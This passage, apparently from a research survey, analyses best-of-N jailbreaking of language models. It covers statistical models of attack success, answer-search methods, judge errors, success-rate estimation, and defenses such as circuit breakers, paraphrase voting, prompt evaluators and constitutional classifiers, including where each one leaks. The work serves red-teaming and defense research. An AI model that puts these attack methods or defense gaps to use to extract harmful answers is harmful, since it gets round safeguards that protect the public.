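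The speech experiments also show how specific a promising prompt can be. When Hughes and colleagues applied the same augmentation to a recording again, the result sounded the same to a human listener but differed slightly in more than half of its digital sample values. Those differences lowered the repeat rate from 14.6% to 9.7%. Adding a spoken "please" and "thanks" to the original request lowered it to 2.5%. At least for speech, then, promising prompts don't seem to come in large groups of similar prompts, which helps explain why an attacker gains little by making small changes to a prompt that has worked.

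### A barrier for the request and a barrier for the prompt

Biroli proposed a model that describes both kinds of rarity with five numbers. It borrows from physics, where a particle has to get over a barrier to escape, and the chance of escape falls exponentially with the barrier's height. In Biroli's version, a harmful answer has to get over two barriers:

p = exp(−α − η/T)

Here α is a barrier shared by all augmentations of a request, η is a second barrier specific to each augmentation, and T is the temperature. If the formula gives a value above 1, p is set to 1.

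For each request, η follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1/β, so low barriers are the most common and very high ones are rare. Requests with a larger β are more susceptible to augmentation. The five numbers are the average and spread of α across requests, the average and spread of log β, and the correlation between α and log β. The correlation is needed because requests with a high α may also tend to have a high or low β.

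Because η can't be negative, no augmentation of a request can have a success probability p above e^(−α) at any temperature. Sampling rarity therefore remains even when an attacker has found the best possible prompt. Input rarity comes from how seldom η is small.

Temperature affects only the second barrier, η. In the smaller of Biroli's two main Qwen models, the average α is 1.81. For a request with this α, an augmentation with p = 5% at temperature 1 has an η of about 1.19. Halving the temperature doubles η/T to 2.37, and p falls to 1.5%. If halving the temperature also doubled α, p would fall to 0.25%.

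To test this, Biroli repeated the attack on 100 requests at five temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5. The fitted α stayed nearly constant, while the second term shrank in proportion to 1/T, as expected under the model. This model's predictions from the data at temperature 1 had errors 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of a model in which temperature scales both barriers.

However, the formula can't hold all the way down to temperature 0. As T approaches zero, η/T grows without limit, so the formula predicts that every augmented prompt will stop working. Hughes and colleagues found that the attack remained effective at temperature 0 and that some prompts worked every time. They attacked different models with a different kind of augmentation, but a result so far from the prediction suggests that the formula describes only moderate temperatures.

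Within that range, a statistical model with five parameters describes the data well. Its average error in the success rate was 3.6 percentage points across all combinations of up to 100 prompts and 100 answers per prompt. Fitting two separate parameters to each of 400 requests, 800 in all, reduced the error only to 3.4 points.

The fitted values also give a repeat rate. Under the model, the average p for a request is e^(−α)·βT/(1 + βT), and the repeat rate, E[p²]/E[p], is e^(−α)·(1 + βT)/(2 + βT). The table gives the results at temperature 1 for a request with each model's average α and average log β. The last row is for changed letters, and the other rows are for noise added to the numerical form of the input.

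| Model | Highest possible p | Average p | Repeat rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 7% | 4.9% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16% | 4.7% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12% | 1.3% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 7.6% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, changed letters | 10% | 1.5% | 5% |

On Gemma, a prompt that has worked once is hardly more likely to succeed when sent again than a random prompt, so nearly all of the rarity of success comes from sampling. On Llama, it is more than four times as likely to succeed as a random prompt. For these typical requests, 100 different prompts would produce at least one success more than 99% of the time on either model. One random prompt sent 100 times would do so about 95% of the time on Gemma but a little less than half the time on Llama.

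The exact repeat rates depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. Biroli fitted a smoother version without a sharp ceiling, which gives 7% for Gemma and 40% for Llama. All the rates also depend on the lenient judge. Biroli checked a sample of its flags by hand, and most were false alarms.

These results are not enough to conclude that the companies' safety training produces different kinds of defense. Biroli tested Gemma and Llama on only 100 requests, with 40 augmentations each, and tuned the noise strength separately for each model. Halving the noise strength on the 3B Qwen model raised the average α from 1.7 to 5.0, with no change to the model itself.

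Comparing Qwen2.5 7B before and after its training to follow instructions and refuse is cleaner, because Biroli used the same noise strength for both versions. The training raised both barriers. The average α rose from 0.56 to 2.14, and the typical size of the augmentation's barrier rose from about 0.1 to 8. A typical attempt's chance of success fell from about 50% to about 1%.

### Reading the outcome from the prompt

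If p is a property of the prompt, it should be possible to estimate it before the model writes anything. Biroli recorded the 3B Qwen model's internal state at the last token of each augmented prompt and fitted a linear formula to predict log p from it. The formula had to predict only how log p varied among augmentations of the same request. On requests not used in the fitting, it explained 69% of that variation (R² = 0.69).

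Repeating the test on the main data gave an R² of 0.67 for the 3B Qwen model, 0.70 for the 7B, 0.76 for Llama and 0.19 for Gemma. Gemma's score is low partly because Biroli had only 32 answers per prompt and could estimate p only roughly, so even a perfect formula would have reached only about 0.44 for Gemma. But its score is also the lowest relative to what was achievable, which fits the finding that its augmentations differ little. On all the models, the formula predicted nothing from the raw input and worked best on the later layers, so the information appears only as the model processes the prompt.

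A correlation like this could arise even if the internal state didn't affect the answer, so Biroli also changed the augmentations. On 30 requests, small adjustments to the noise moved the formula's reading up or down by about one standard deviation. The share of answers that the lenient judge flagged rose from 5.6% to 16.4% with adjustments in one direction and fell to 2.2% with adjustments in the other. Equally large adjustments in random directions had almost no effect. The stricter judge flagged about a tenth as many answers, but the share it flagged changed in the same directions. This is strong evidence that the prompt causes much of the difference in p.

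R² measures how well the formula predicts each prompt's probability of a harmful answer, so an R² of 0.69 doesn't mean that the prompt accounts for 69% of the successes. Even someone who knows that a prompt has p = 0.05 can't tell which of its next twenty answers, if any, will be harmful.

### Searching the answers to one prompt

Most research on jailbreaks looks for better prompts. In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) kept the prompt fixed and searched the answers. They tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 100 requests from each of four test sets. With unaltered requests at temperature 1, the average success rate was 45% with 16 answers per request and 70% with 64. With 1,024 answers, the rate ranged from 73% to 100%, depending on the model and test set.

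These rates are far higher than the 3% to 19% that plain resampling seems to have reached with 500 answers on the commercial models of 2024. The two teams used different requests and judged the answers differently, but the gap is so large that harmful answers to an unaltered prompt were probably much less rare on these small open models. An attacker's success without altering the prompt therefore depends heavily on the model.

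When a model tends to refuse a request, most of its repeated answers are near copies of the same refusal. Hajra and colleagues avoided much of this repetition by generating 1,024 short openings and keeping a smaller set that was both fluent and varied in meaning. They extended those openings and repeated the selection until 64 full answers remained. These 64 answers achieved at least 97% of the success rate of 1,024 ordinary ones and took 8% to 29% of the time. The selection uses the model's internal states, so in this form the method is mainly useful to developers.

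A developer can then train the model on the failures it finds. In one experiment, a model gave at least one harmful answer in 64 samples for 75% of requests. Training on harmful answers from ordinary sampling reduced this to 36%, and training on the more varied set reduced it to 24%. Hajra and colleagues measured the improvement with ordinary sampling from fixed prompts, so it might not carry over to augmented prompts.

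The researchers also compared answer search with five established methods for finding adversarial prompts, none of which used random augmentation. On Qwen2.5 7B, these methods had success rates of 15% to 48%, while sampling 16 ordinary answers to the plain request reached 49%. The comparison is uneven because each adversarial prompt was scored on only one answer. When they sampled more answers to the prompts from three of the methods, each method's success rate kept rising.

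The two searches worked best together on Qwen3 32B, a larger model that resisted plain resampling. The table shows the results on one test set with and without a small fixed change to each prompt.

| Prompt | Answers per request | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 64 | 15% |
| Unaltered | 1,024 | 56% |
| Altered | 1, greedy decoding | 64% |
| Altered | 64 | 99% |

The altered prompt succeeded without random sampling on 64% of the requests, and random sampling succeeded on nearly all the rest. Hajra and colleagues describe the two searches as complementary because changing the prompt makes harmful answers more probable and repeated sampling then finds them. However, the altered wording was already known to work. An attacker who draws augmentations at random doesn't know in advance which prompts are worth sampling repeatedly, and the convexity argument favors using a new prompt for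 each attempt.

### Forecasts from each prompt's own probability

A developer who knows p for each of a large number of prompts can calculate what Jones and colleagues call worst-query risk and aggregate risk. Worst-query risk is the largest p, which shows whether any prompt works reliably. Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each prompt once.

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can be very different. If 10,000 prompts each have p = 0.0005, the worst-query risk is only 0.05%, but the aggregate risk is above 99%. Jones and colleagues found that aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high p. In such a case there are no reliable jailbreaks, so searching for them and blocking each one would do little.

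To forecast the worst-query risk, they estimated p for 100 to 1,000 queries and used only the ten highest values. They found that −log p for the most dangerous of n queries falls approximately as a power law in n. Suppose the highest p is 1% among 100 queries and 5% among 1,000. Then −log p falls from 4.6 to 3.0, which means it is multiplied by 0.65. If each further tenfold increase in n multiplies it by the same factor, the highest p will be about 14% among 10,000 queries and 28% among 100,000.

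The researchers tested such forecasts on Anthropic models from 2024, using up to 90,000 queries that sought dangerous chemical or biological information. Their forecast of the highest p was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling answers. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts in that test were right 75% of the time about whether the highest p would exceed one half. All of these forecasts assume that future queries resemble the tested ones, so they don't cover an attacker who adapts.

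The power law and Biroli's model conflict on how well the best prompt can work. If −log p for the best prompt keeps falling toward zero, p approaches 1, and a long enough search will find a prompt that works almost every time. In Biroli's model, p for the best prompt can never exceed a ceiling of e^(−α), which is 7% for a typical request on Gemma. Both studies may be right about their own data, since Jones and colleagues had a model write differently worded queries, while Biroli made random changes to a fixed wording. Testing whether best-of-N attacks have such a ceiling would require sampling many answers to the few best prompts among thousands of augmentations.

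## How a success is counted

A measured p is the chance that a judge flags an answer as harmful, not the chance that the answer is harmful. A small difference between the two hardly matters in a test with one attempt per request, but it can determine the result over thousands of attempts.

### Judge errors under repetition

Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, and its errors are independent. With one attempt per request, the reported success rate will be about 0.1%. With 1,000 attempts per request, it will be about 63%, the same as if each attempt had a real 0.1% chance of success. The table shows the success rate that a tester would report for this model.

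| Harmless answers wrongly flagged | N = 1 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If the judge catches every harmful answer but also flags a share ε of the harmless ones, an attempt with a true success probability of p appears to succeed with probability p + ε(1 − p). With p = 0.0001 and ε = 0.001, about ten of every eleven flagged answers are harmless, even though the judge is right about 99.9% of all answers.

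Missed harmful answers distort the results less than false alarms do. A judge that misses half of the harmful answers halves the measured p, so the attack seems to need twice as many attempts. But if the model never answers a request harmfully, the measured p stays at zero unless false alarms make the request look like a success.

Hughes and colleagues noticed that the judge often wrongly flagged very short answers, restated requests, and attempts to decode odd text instead of answering it. To keep these false alarms from ending an attack early, they counted a flagged answer only if it was longer than 50 words, differed from the request by more than eight words, and contained none of certain phrases that models tend to use when trying to decode text. The length rule may also have excluded some brief but harmful answers.

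Hughes and colleagues' manual review removed further false alarms but produced the false plateaus for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, because the attack did not resume after a person overruled the judge. If this happens to 10 of 159 requests, the success rate cannot exceed 94%, however large N is. They suggested continuing such attacks where they had stopped.

### Two judges and a human audit

Biroli had two automatic judges label the same 12 million answers from a small Qwen model. The lenient judge, a small model called Granite Guardian, flagged 4.4% of them. The strict judge, HarmBench's own classifier, flagged 0.3%. Only 0.12% of the answers were flagged by both.

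In a blind audit, Biroli hand-labeled 500 answers from a separate run of 4 million. An answer counted as harmful if it gave any of the requested content, even in partial or degraded form. After excluding 37 unclear cases and weighting the rest to represent the whole run, Biroli upheld 14% of the lenient judge's flags and 79% of the strict judge's.

| Judges' verdicts | Answers in the run | Harmful according to the audit |
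|---|---|---|
| Both flagged | 5,092 | 88% |
| Only the strict judge flagged | 6,118 | 73% |
| Only the lenient judge flagged, 20 hardest requests | 2,893 | 2% |
| Only the lenient judge flagged, other requests | 166,159 | 12% |
| Neither flagged | 3,819,738 | 3% |

The 3% in the last row, applied to 3.8 million answers, comes to roughly 119,000 harmful answers that neither judge flagged, compared with about 29,000 that at least one judge did. The 3% is uncertain because it rests on three harmful answers among 96, and the plausible range is 1% to 9%. But even at 1%, the judges would have missed more harmful answers than they caught. The strict judge is usually right when it flags an answer, but it seems to miss most of what a person would call harmful.

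A tester can't correct for false alarms by subtracting one error rate, because the rate varies between requests. When Biroli assumed a single rate for the lenient judge, the best fit was about 0.3%. But on the 20 hardest requests, the judge flagged about 1.4% of answers, nearly all of them wrongly. At that rate, a request with no harmful answers has about a 76% chance of counting as a success within 100 attempts.

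Changing the judge greatly changed the level of Biroli's success curve. A typical request had a p of about 4.6% under the lenient judge and 0.15% under the strict one, so the attack appeared to need about 30 times as many attempts under the strict judge. Any estimate of how many attempts an attacker needs therefore depends on the judge. The general shape of the curve changed much less. On the larger Qwen model, the exponent of the failure rate rose under both judges, and under the lenient one it went from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000.

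*Depth, Not Breadth* compares two other judges on 310,000 answers from 31 tests. GPT-5-mini, a general OpenAI model, followed HarmBench's instructions to flag only answers that carried out the request. WildGuard, a classifier designed to detect harmful content, also tended to flag answers that merely repeated a harmful request. The two agreed on 87.6% of the answers, but judges can agree often just because both flag few answers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their median agreement across the tests was 0.41.

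In the test where the two judges differed most, GPT-5-mini flagged 1.9% of the answers and WildGuard flagged 18.2%. After 100 attempts per request, the success rate was 41% according to GPT-5-mini and 99% according to WildGuard. Repeated attempts had widened the gap from 16 percentage points to 58, even though both judged the same answers.

The study uses GPT-5-mini as the judge for its main results because the model's verdicts agreed fairly well with one author's labels on 100 answers. None of those answers came from a best-of-N attack, so they don't show how often GPT-5-mini gives false positives over many attempts.

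### Grades of severity

Answers correctly judged harmful can range from general mentions of the topic to details that someone could use. Hughes and colleagues counted any answer with information relevant to the harmful request, even if it was incomplete, because small pieces could still help with misuse. They also counted answers that a defense had cut off midway if harmful information came before the cut. They describe most of their successes as comprehensive.

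*Depth, Not Breadth* measures this difference by having GPT-5-mini grade the answers it had already flagged:

- Grade 0 is an answer with the structure of a harmful one but no substance, such as placeholders or a restatement of the request.
- Grade 1 is an answer that is concrete in places but lacks the details needed to use it.
- Grade 2 is an answer with usable details specific to the task.

In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, with 100 attempts at each of 100 requests, 67 requests counted as successes, but only 24 had a grade 2 answer. Of the 469 flagged answers, 53% were grade 0, 35% grade 1 and 12% grade 2. Many of the grade 0 answers were arguably not successes, since a person following the study's labeling rules would have marked a mere restatement as safe.

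The same test on other models gave similar or larger reductions. When only grade 2 answers counted, the number of successful requests fell from 22 to 8 on Qwen2.5 7B and from 15 to 1 on Gemma 2 9B. These grades depend on the grader, just as success rates depend on the judge, so the ratio of about one in three on Llama and Qwen may not hold with a different grader.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance of getting a severe answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than 60 of the 10,000 answers (about 0.6%) were grade 2, but they were spread over 24% of the requests. A low share of usable answers therefore gives little protection if the attacker needs only one. However, the attacker must also recognize that answer among the vaguer ones, which may be harder than telling an answer from a refusal.

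### Estimating the success rate from stored attempts

Once the judge has labeled the answers, a tester can calculate ASR@N for many values of N without running the attack again. The simplest way is to make a fixed number of attempts, m, at every request and continue even after a success. If k of the m attempts succeeded, the estimated chance that N attempts would include at least one success is

1 − C(m − k, N) / C(m, N)

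C(m, N) is the number of ways to choose N attempts from the m stored ones, and C(m − k, N) is the number of ways to choose N that all failed. If there are fewer than N failures, every choice includes a success and the estimate is 1. Averaging the estimates over all requests gives ASR@N. Biroli and *Depth, Not Breadth* use this formula.

Suppose 2 of 10 stored attempts succeeded, and we want the chance of success within 3 attempts. There are 120 ways to choose 3 attempts from 10, and 56 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

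The exact formula is right on average if the attempts are independent and the tester chose m in advance. It can't estimate success beyond m attempts, which requires a fitted curve. A simpler method takes p as 2/10 and calculates 1 − 0.8³, which gives 49%, but its results are too low on average. The chance of at least one success rises more and more slowly as p increases, so overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

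Hughes and colleagues stopped at the first success, which saved money but made early success harder to estimate. When they shuffled a record whose only success came at attempt n, the success landed among the first N attempts with probability N/n. The exact formula also gives N/n for one success in n attempts, but it assumes n was fixed in advance. Here the attempts ended because one succeeded, so successes are overrepresented in the record.

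If a request has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, its chance of success within 100 attempts is 63%. Estimating this by shuffling records that end at the first success gives an average of about 85%. Counting the requests whose first success came by attempt N would avoid this bias, though the resulting curve would be less smooth.

The published success rates for small N are therefore probably too high. Because first successes were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, reaching the success rate that shuffling gives for N attempts would take about 2.7N attempts. The 41% reported for Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 100 attempts may be closer to its true rate after 270. The rates at the largest N are unaffected, because shuffling a whole record doesn't change whether it contains a success.

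### Repeated answers

These estimates also assume that the stored attempts are real repetitions of the attack. If a fixed prompt produces the same answer 100 times and the judge labels every copy alike, the tester has in effect stored one attempt 100 times. Then k is either 0 or 100, and the formula gives the same result for every N.

*Depth, Not Breadth* reports this mistake in its own experiments. One of its attacks sent a fixed prompt for each request at temperature 0, so the 100 answers differed only through small numerical effects. Each answer was genuine and looked normal, so reading individual answers could not have revealed the problem. The researchers found it by counting the different prompts, then raised the temperature to 1 and reran all the experiments.

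As a check, they recommend counting the distinct answers to each request, dividing by the number of attempts, and reporting the median over all requests. After the correction, this figure was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main tests. A value near 0.01 for 100 attempts would mean nearly all the answers were copies.

A low value doesn't always indicate a mistake. A gate that blocks a prompt usually returns a fixed refusal, so an effective gate produces many identical answers even if all the prompts were different. A model that refuses in nearly the same words every time has a similar effect. Counting distinct prompts as well as distinct answers helps identify these cases.

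A high value doesn't prove that a test is sound either, because answers can differ in trivial ways. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Anthropic models at temperature 0. The answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model like Sonnet could therefore give many distinct answers to a fixed prompt, even at a setting meant to remove randomness.

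### Any attempt or every attempt

ASR@N requires only one success in N attempts. Monteuuis and colleagues propose a stricter measure that requires every one of k checks to find a harmful result. If each check independently succeeds with probability p, the two measures are

any of k: 1 − (1 − p)^k

all of k: p^k

If each check succeeds with probability p = 0.5, then over k = 10 checks the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9%, and the chance that all ten succeed is 0.1%. As k grows, the any-of-k rate rises toward the share of cases where p is above zero, and the all-of-k rate falls toward the share where p is exactly 1.

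The any-of-N rate measures how often a persistent attacker gets a harmful answer at least once, which is the relevant measure when one answer is enough to cause harm. The all-of-N rate measures how dependably a jailbreak works, which matters if someone wants to publish a prompt or build a tool around it. A low all-of-N rate is no evidence that a model resists repeated attempts. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, most of the prompts failed more often than they worked, but the attack that found them still had a high success rate.

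Monteuuis and colleagues tested best-of-N jailbreaking and three other attacks on open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Requiring ten harmful verdicts from the judge model instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points, but the drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0. The lower rates therefore came from the judge's inconsistent verdicts and don't show how consistently the prompts worked. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the paper describes the test set as ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another.

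They also changed the search to accept a jailbreak only after ten harmful verdicts in a row. This raised the success rate under the ten-verdict test by 12 to 30 points, as one would expect if stopping at the first flag tends to select borderline answers that the judge happened to flag once.

A tester can combine the two rules by counting a request as a success if any attempt works, but accepting an attempt only when several verdicts agree that it worked. If a judge has an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging a particular harmless answer on each verdict, three verdicts will all be wrong only 0.1% of the time. Repeated verdicts don't help if the judge wrongly flags the answer every time, and catching that error takes a different judge or a person.

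## Defenses that act on a single request

A defense that stops 99% of attempts can stop a persistent attacker on almost every request or on almost none, depending on which 1% of attempts get through. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model would answer every attempt harmfully without a defense. The table shows how many of 100 requests would succeed at least once against each of three defenses that stop 99% of attempts on average.

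| How the defense fails | N = 1 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has a 1% chance of getting through | 1 | 63 | over 99 |
| Attempts at ten requests get through 10% of the time, the rest never | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Attempts at one request always get through, the rest never | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish these defenses. The first errs independently on each attempt, so it only delays the attacker. The third fails on one request at the first attempt, but further attempts don't get any more requests past it.

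Real models also refuse many attempts without an added defense. A defense that lets through a random share q of attempts multiplies each attempt's chance of success by q, so the attacker needs about 1/q times as many attempts. With q = 1%, 10,000 attempts per request on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have had a success rate of about 41%, the same as 100 attempts without the defense, instead of 78%. A defense that blocks every attempt at some requests would instead limit the success rate, however many attempts the attacker makes.

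### Refusal training and circuit breakers

Refusal training lowers p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, for most requests, but by very unequal amounts. In Biroli's comparison of Qwen2.5 7B before and after this training, the typical p fell to about 1%, while one standard deviation in log p grew from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of nearly 6. On the fitted bell curve, about one request in six still had a p above 7% after training, which makes success within 100 attempts almost certain, while another sixth had a p below 0.2%.

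Circuit breakers act on the answer. Developers retrain the model so that the internal states that normally accompany harmful text lead to a refusal or gibberish. In principle, this should work however the attacker spells the request, because the model has to pass through similar states to write the harmful answer.

Circuit breakers gave partial protection. After 10,000 attempts per request, Hughes and colleagues had succeeded on 52% of requests against a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, compared with 94% against a related model without them. They also tested Cygnet, a system from the company Gray Swan that combines circuit breakers with undisclosed defenses. After adjusting its system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every request), they succeeded on 67% of requests. Some of these successes may have been partial answers that the defense cut off too late.

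Circuit breakers probably didn't reduce p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, by the same factor for every request, since they seem to have changed which requests were hard to jailbreak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) later retested circuit breakers and other defenses that rely on training against known attacks, and found that attacks adapted to each defense could get past them.

A newer defense, described in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), uses a detector that reads the model's internal state and steers the model toward a refusal if the request looks harmful. This cut the success rate of a jailbreak other than Best-of-N from 98.2% to 3.3% over 600 prompts. The detector never fired on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, so the model's score didn't change.

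We can't tell from the 3.3% how well the detector would work against repeated attempts, because its failures could be spread over all requests or confined to a few.

### Consistency training and longer reasoning

Best-of-N jailbreaking exploits a model's inconsistent responses to prompts that mean the same thing. Consistency training tries to remove this inconsistency. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes training a model to refuse a disguised request just as it refuses the plain one. The training data pair 100 HarmBench requests with jailbreak versions of them, and the test uses 100 other requests. These jailbreaks rewrite the request, for instance as role-play, so resisting them wouldn't show that a model also resists random changes in spelling.

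Even if a model treated altered prompts exactly like the originals, an attacker could still resample the original prompt many times, which seems to have succeeded on 3% to 19% of requests to commercial models in 2024. The remaining risk can be much larger on a small open model. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports that sampling 100 answers to each unaltered request succeeded on 52 of 100 requests on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 89 when the attacker altered each copy.

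A model that reasons longer before answering has more opportunity to work out what an oddly written prompt means. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer and measured how often various attacks succeeded. The share of successful samples fell toward zero in many cases, but with important exceptions, although the researchers had not trained the models against these attacks.

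When an attacker can try repeatedly, it matters how close to zero the share of successful attempts gets. The model also samples new reasoning on each attempt, so it may refuse one attempt and give a harmful answer on another. The earlier best-of-N results for o1-mini suggest that reasoning of ordinary length delays the attack but does not stop it.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that longer reasoning also helped smaller open models resist prompt injection and attempts to extract protected information. But it made the models less robust when the attacker could read the reasoning. Anyone who runs an open model can read its reasoning, and harmful details there are as useful to an attacker as those in the final answer.

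### Normalizing, paraphrasing and voting

Another approach is to remove the variation before the prompt reaches the model. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists several such defenses, including paraphrasing the prompt and splitting it into tokens differently. It also describes filters that reject prompts containing unusual combinations of words.

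The simplest defense of this type is normalization, which puts text into a standard form. If it turned 100 altered copies of a request into the same prompt, the attacker would gain nothing by altering them. The normalizer in *Depth, Not Breadth* standardized characters, changed capitals to lowercase and removed extra spaces. All 100 copies of each request were still different afterward, because the normalizer undid the changes to capitals but left other changes to letters in place.

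On Llama 3.1 8B, this normalizer raised the success rate of a single attempt from 11.3% to 15.0%, probably because the cleaned-up requests were easier to read. After 100 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 89 of 100 requests with or without the normalizer. A spelling corrector might turn more of the altered copies into the same text, but the attacker could still send that text repeatedly and sample new responses. Text normalization also can't help when the request arrives as speech or as words in a picture.

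In paraphrasing, another model restates the prompt, which should remove most odd spelling. Perturb-and-vote methods make several changed versions of each incoming prompt, get an answer to each, and use the majority result to decide whether to refuse. SmoothLLM, an early example, randomly changes characters. In principle, it works well against jailbreaks that depend on an exact string, because changing a few characters usually breaks them.

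Voting affects easy and hard requests very differently. If each of five answers is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are harmful is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.01, this is about 0.001%, so the vote makes success a thousand times rarer. For p = 0.1, it is 0.9%, or about twelve times rarer. For p = 0.5, it is still 50%, and for p = 0.8, it rises to 94%. Voting therefore helps against requests the model already tends to refuse, but not against those it usually answers.

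*Depth, Not Breadth* tested a method that paraphrases each prompt five times and takes a vote. The table gives its results against random changes to letters and capitalization, with 100 attempts at each of 100 requests.

| Model | Success per attempt, no defense | Success per attempt, voting | Requests lost, no defense | Requests lost, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3% | 3.7% | 89 | 67 |
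| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.4% | 11.4% | 92 | 84 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.3% | 1.9% | 62 | 41 |

An attack on a request succeeds if at least one attempt gets a harmful answer. On Llama, the vote made single attempts about three times less likely to succeed, but it stopped only a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

The vote also helped less than the formula might suggest. If every attempt on Gemma had the same p of 4.3%, five independent votes would reduce the rate to 0.07%, but the measured rate was 1.9%. Differences between requests could explain much of the gap, because most harmful answers come from the easy requests, where voting helps least. Paraphrasing may also contribute by making a request more readable, as normalization did.

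Even these results may be too favorable, because the researchers gave the voting method's internal judge the unaltered request, which a real defender wouldn't have. The method also takes a lot of compute, since the model has to answer five versions of every prompt.

### An evaluator that reads the prompt first

Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, tested a defense specifically against best-of-N jailbreaking. Before the main model receives a prompt, a language model evaluates several times whether the prompt could be dangerous to answer or might be a jailbreak attempt. Each "yes" adds two points and each "no" subtracts one. The defense blocks the prompt if the total is positive, which happens when more than a third of the answers are "yes".

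The researchers used two evaluators, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five votes per prompt and Llama 3 8B with 25. Both blocked all 1,045 successful prompts that Hughes and colleagues had published. They also blocked between 99.5% and 100% of the prompts in each of three other sets, which contained 3,590 altered prompts in total. The Llama evaluator even blocked 99.8% of a sample of prompts that had jailbroken the same Llama model when it was answering them.

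This result makes sense because a model has to understand a request to answer it, and if it understands the request, it can usually classify it. Odd spelling may help the evaluator, whose instructions mention jailbreak attempts. The Llama evaluator missed two of the 159 requests when they were in their original spelling.

Armstrong and colleagues estimated that the evaluator would make the attack "500 times or so harder", assuming it is equally likely to catch every altered prompt. But the seven prompts that the Claude evaluator missed, out of 4,635, came from only four of the 159 requests. Three were altered versions of a single request for racist abuse.

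The two sets of prompts with those three misses contained about 16 copies of each request, so the evaluator missed roughly one in five copies of this one. An attacker making this request would therefore need about five times as many attempts, not 500 times as many. This estimate is rough because it rests on three misses, but it shows that the average may be a poor guide to the requests the defense handles worst.

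For most other requests, the protection could be far stronger than 500-fold, but the test averaged only about 29 altered prompts per request, too few to establish this for any one of them. If the evaluator had a 5% chance of missing each altered prompt for some request, it would still have about a one-in-four chance of catching all 29. The four requests it missed were for offensive or slanted writing, which it may not have classified as dangerous, so it may do better on requests for dangerous instructions.

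The evidence on harmless prompts is also limited. The Claude evaluator blocked none of 250 and the Llama evaluator blocked one, but a sample of that size could show no errors even if the true error rate were above 1%. The harmless prompts were unaltered, so the test doesn't measure how often the evaluator would block harmless prompts from people who type carelessly. The defense adds five or 25 evaluator calls to every prompt, although about 12 seemed to be enough for Llama.

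The researchers also had the Llama evaluator read the answers. It blocked only 760 of 1,000 answers to prompts that had apparently succeeded, but these included the answers to all three prompts in this set that one of the prompt evaluators had missed. A second check with a lower block rate can still be useful if it catches what the first one misses.

### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

Specialized classifiers can do the same job with less computation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's system, which starts with a written list of permitted and forbidden content. A language model generates examples of both kinds, which are then translated, paraphrased and altered with known jailbreak techniques. One classifier trained on these examples screens the prompt. Another scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it midway.

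With these classifiers, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that weren't used in training, compared with 14% without them. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the system used 23.7% more compute. The classifiers covered only chemical weapons, so they wouldn't have blocked most HarmBench requests. The tests included many kinds of jailbreak, so the 95% figure doesn't measure how often the classifiers block random augmentation.

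The researchers were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a reward program found one that worked against the first generation of classifiers.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) made two main changes in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. An "exchange classifier" reads the answer together with the prompt, because some harmful answers look harmless on their own. A first stage that uses little computing power checks all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. In the final system, this first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to internal states the model computes anyway. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

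| System | Added computing, first row = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

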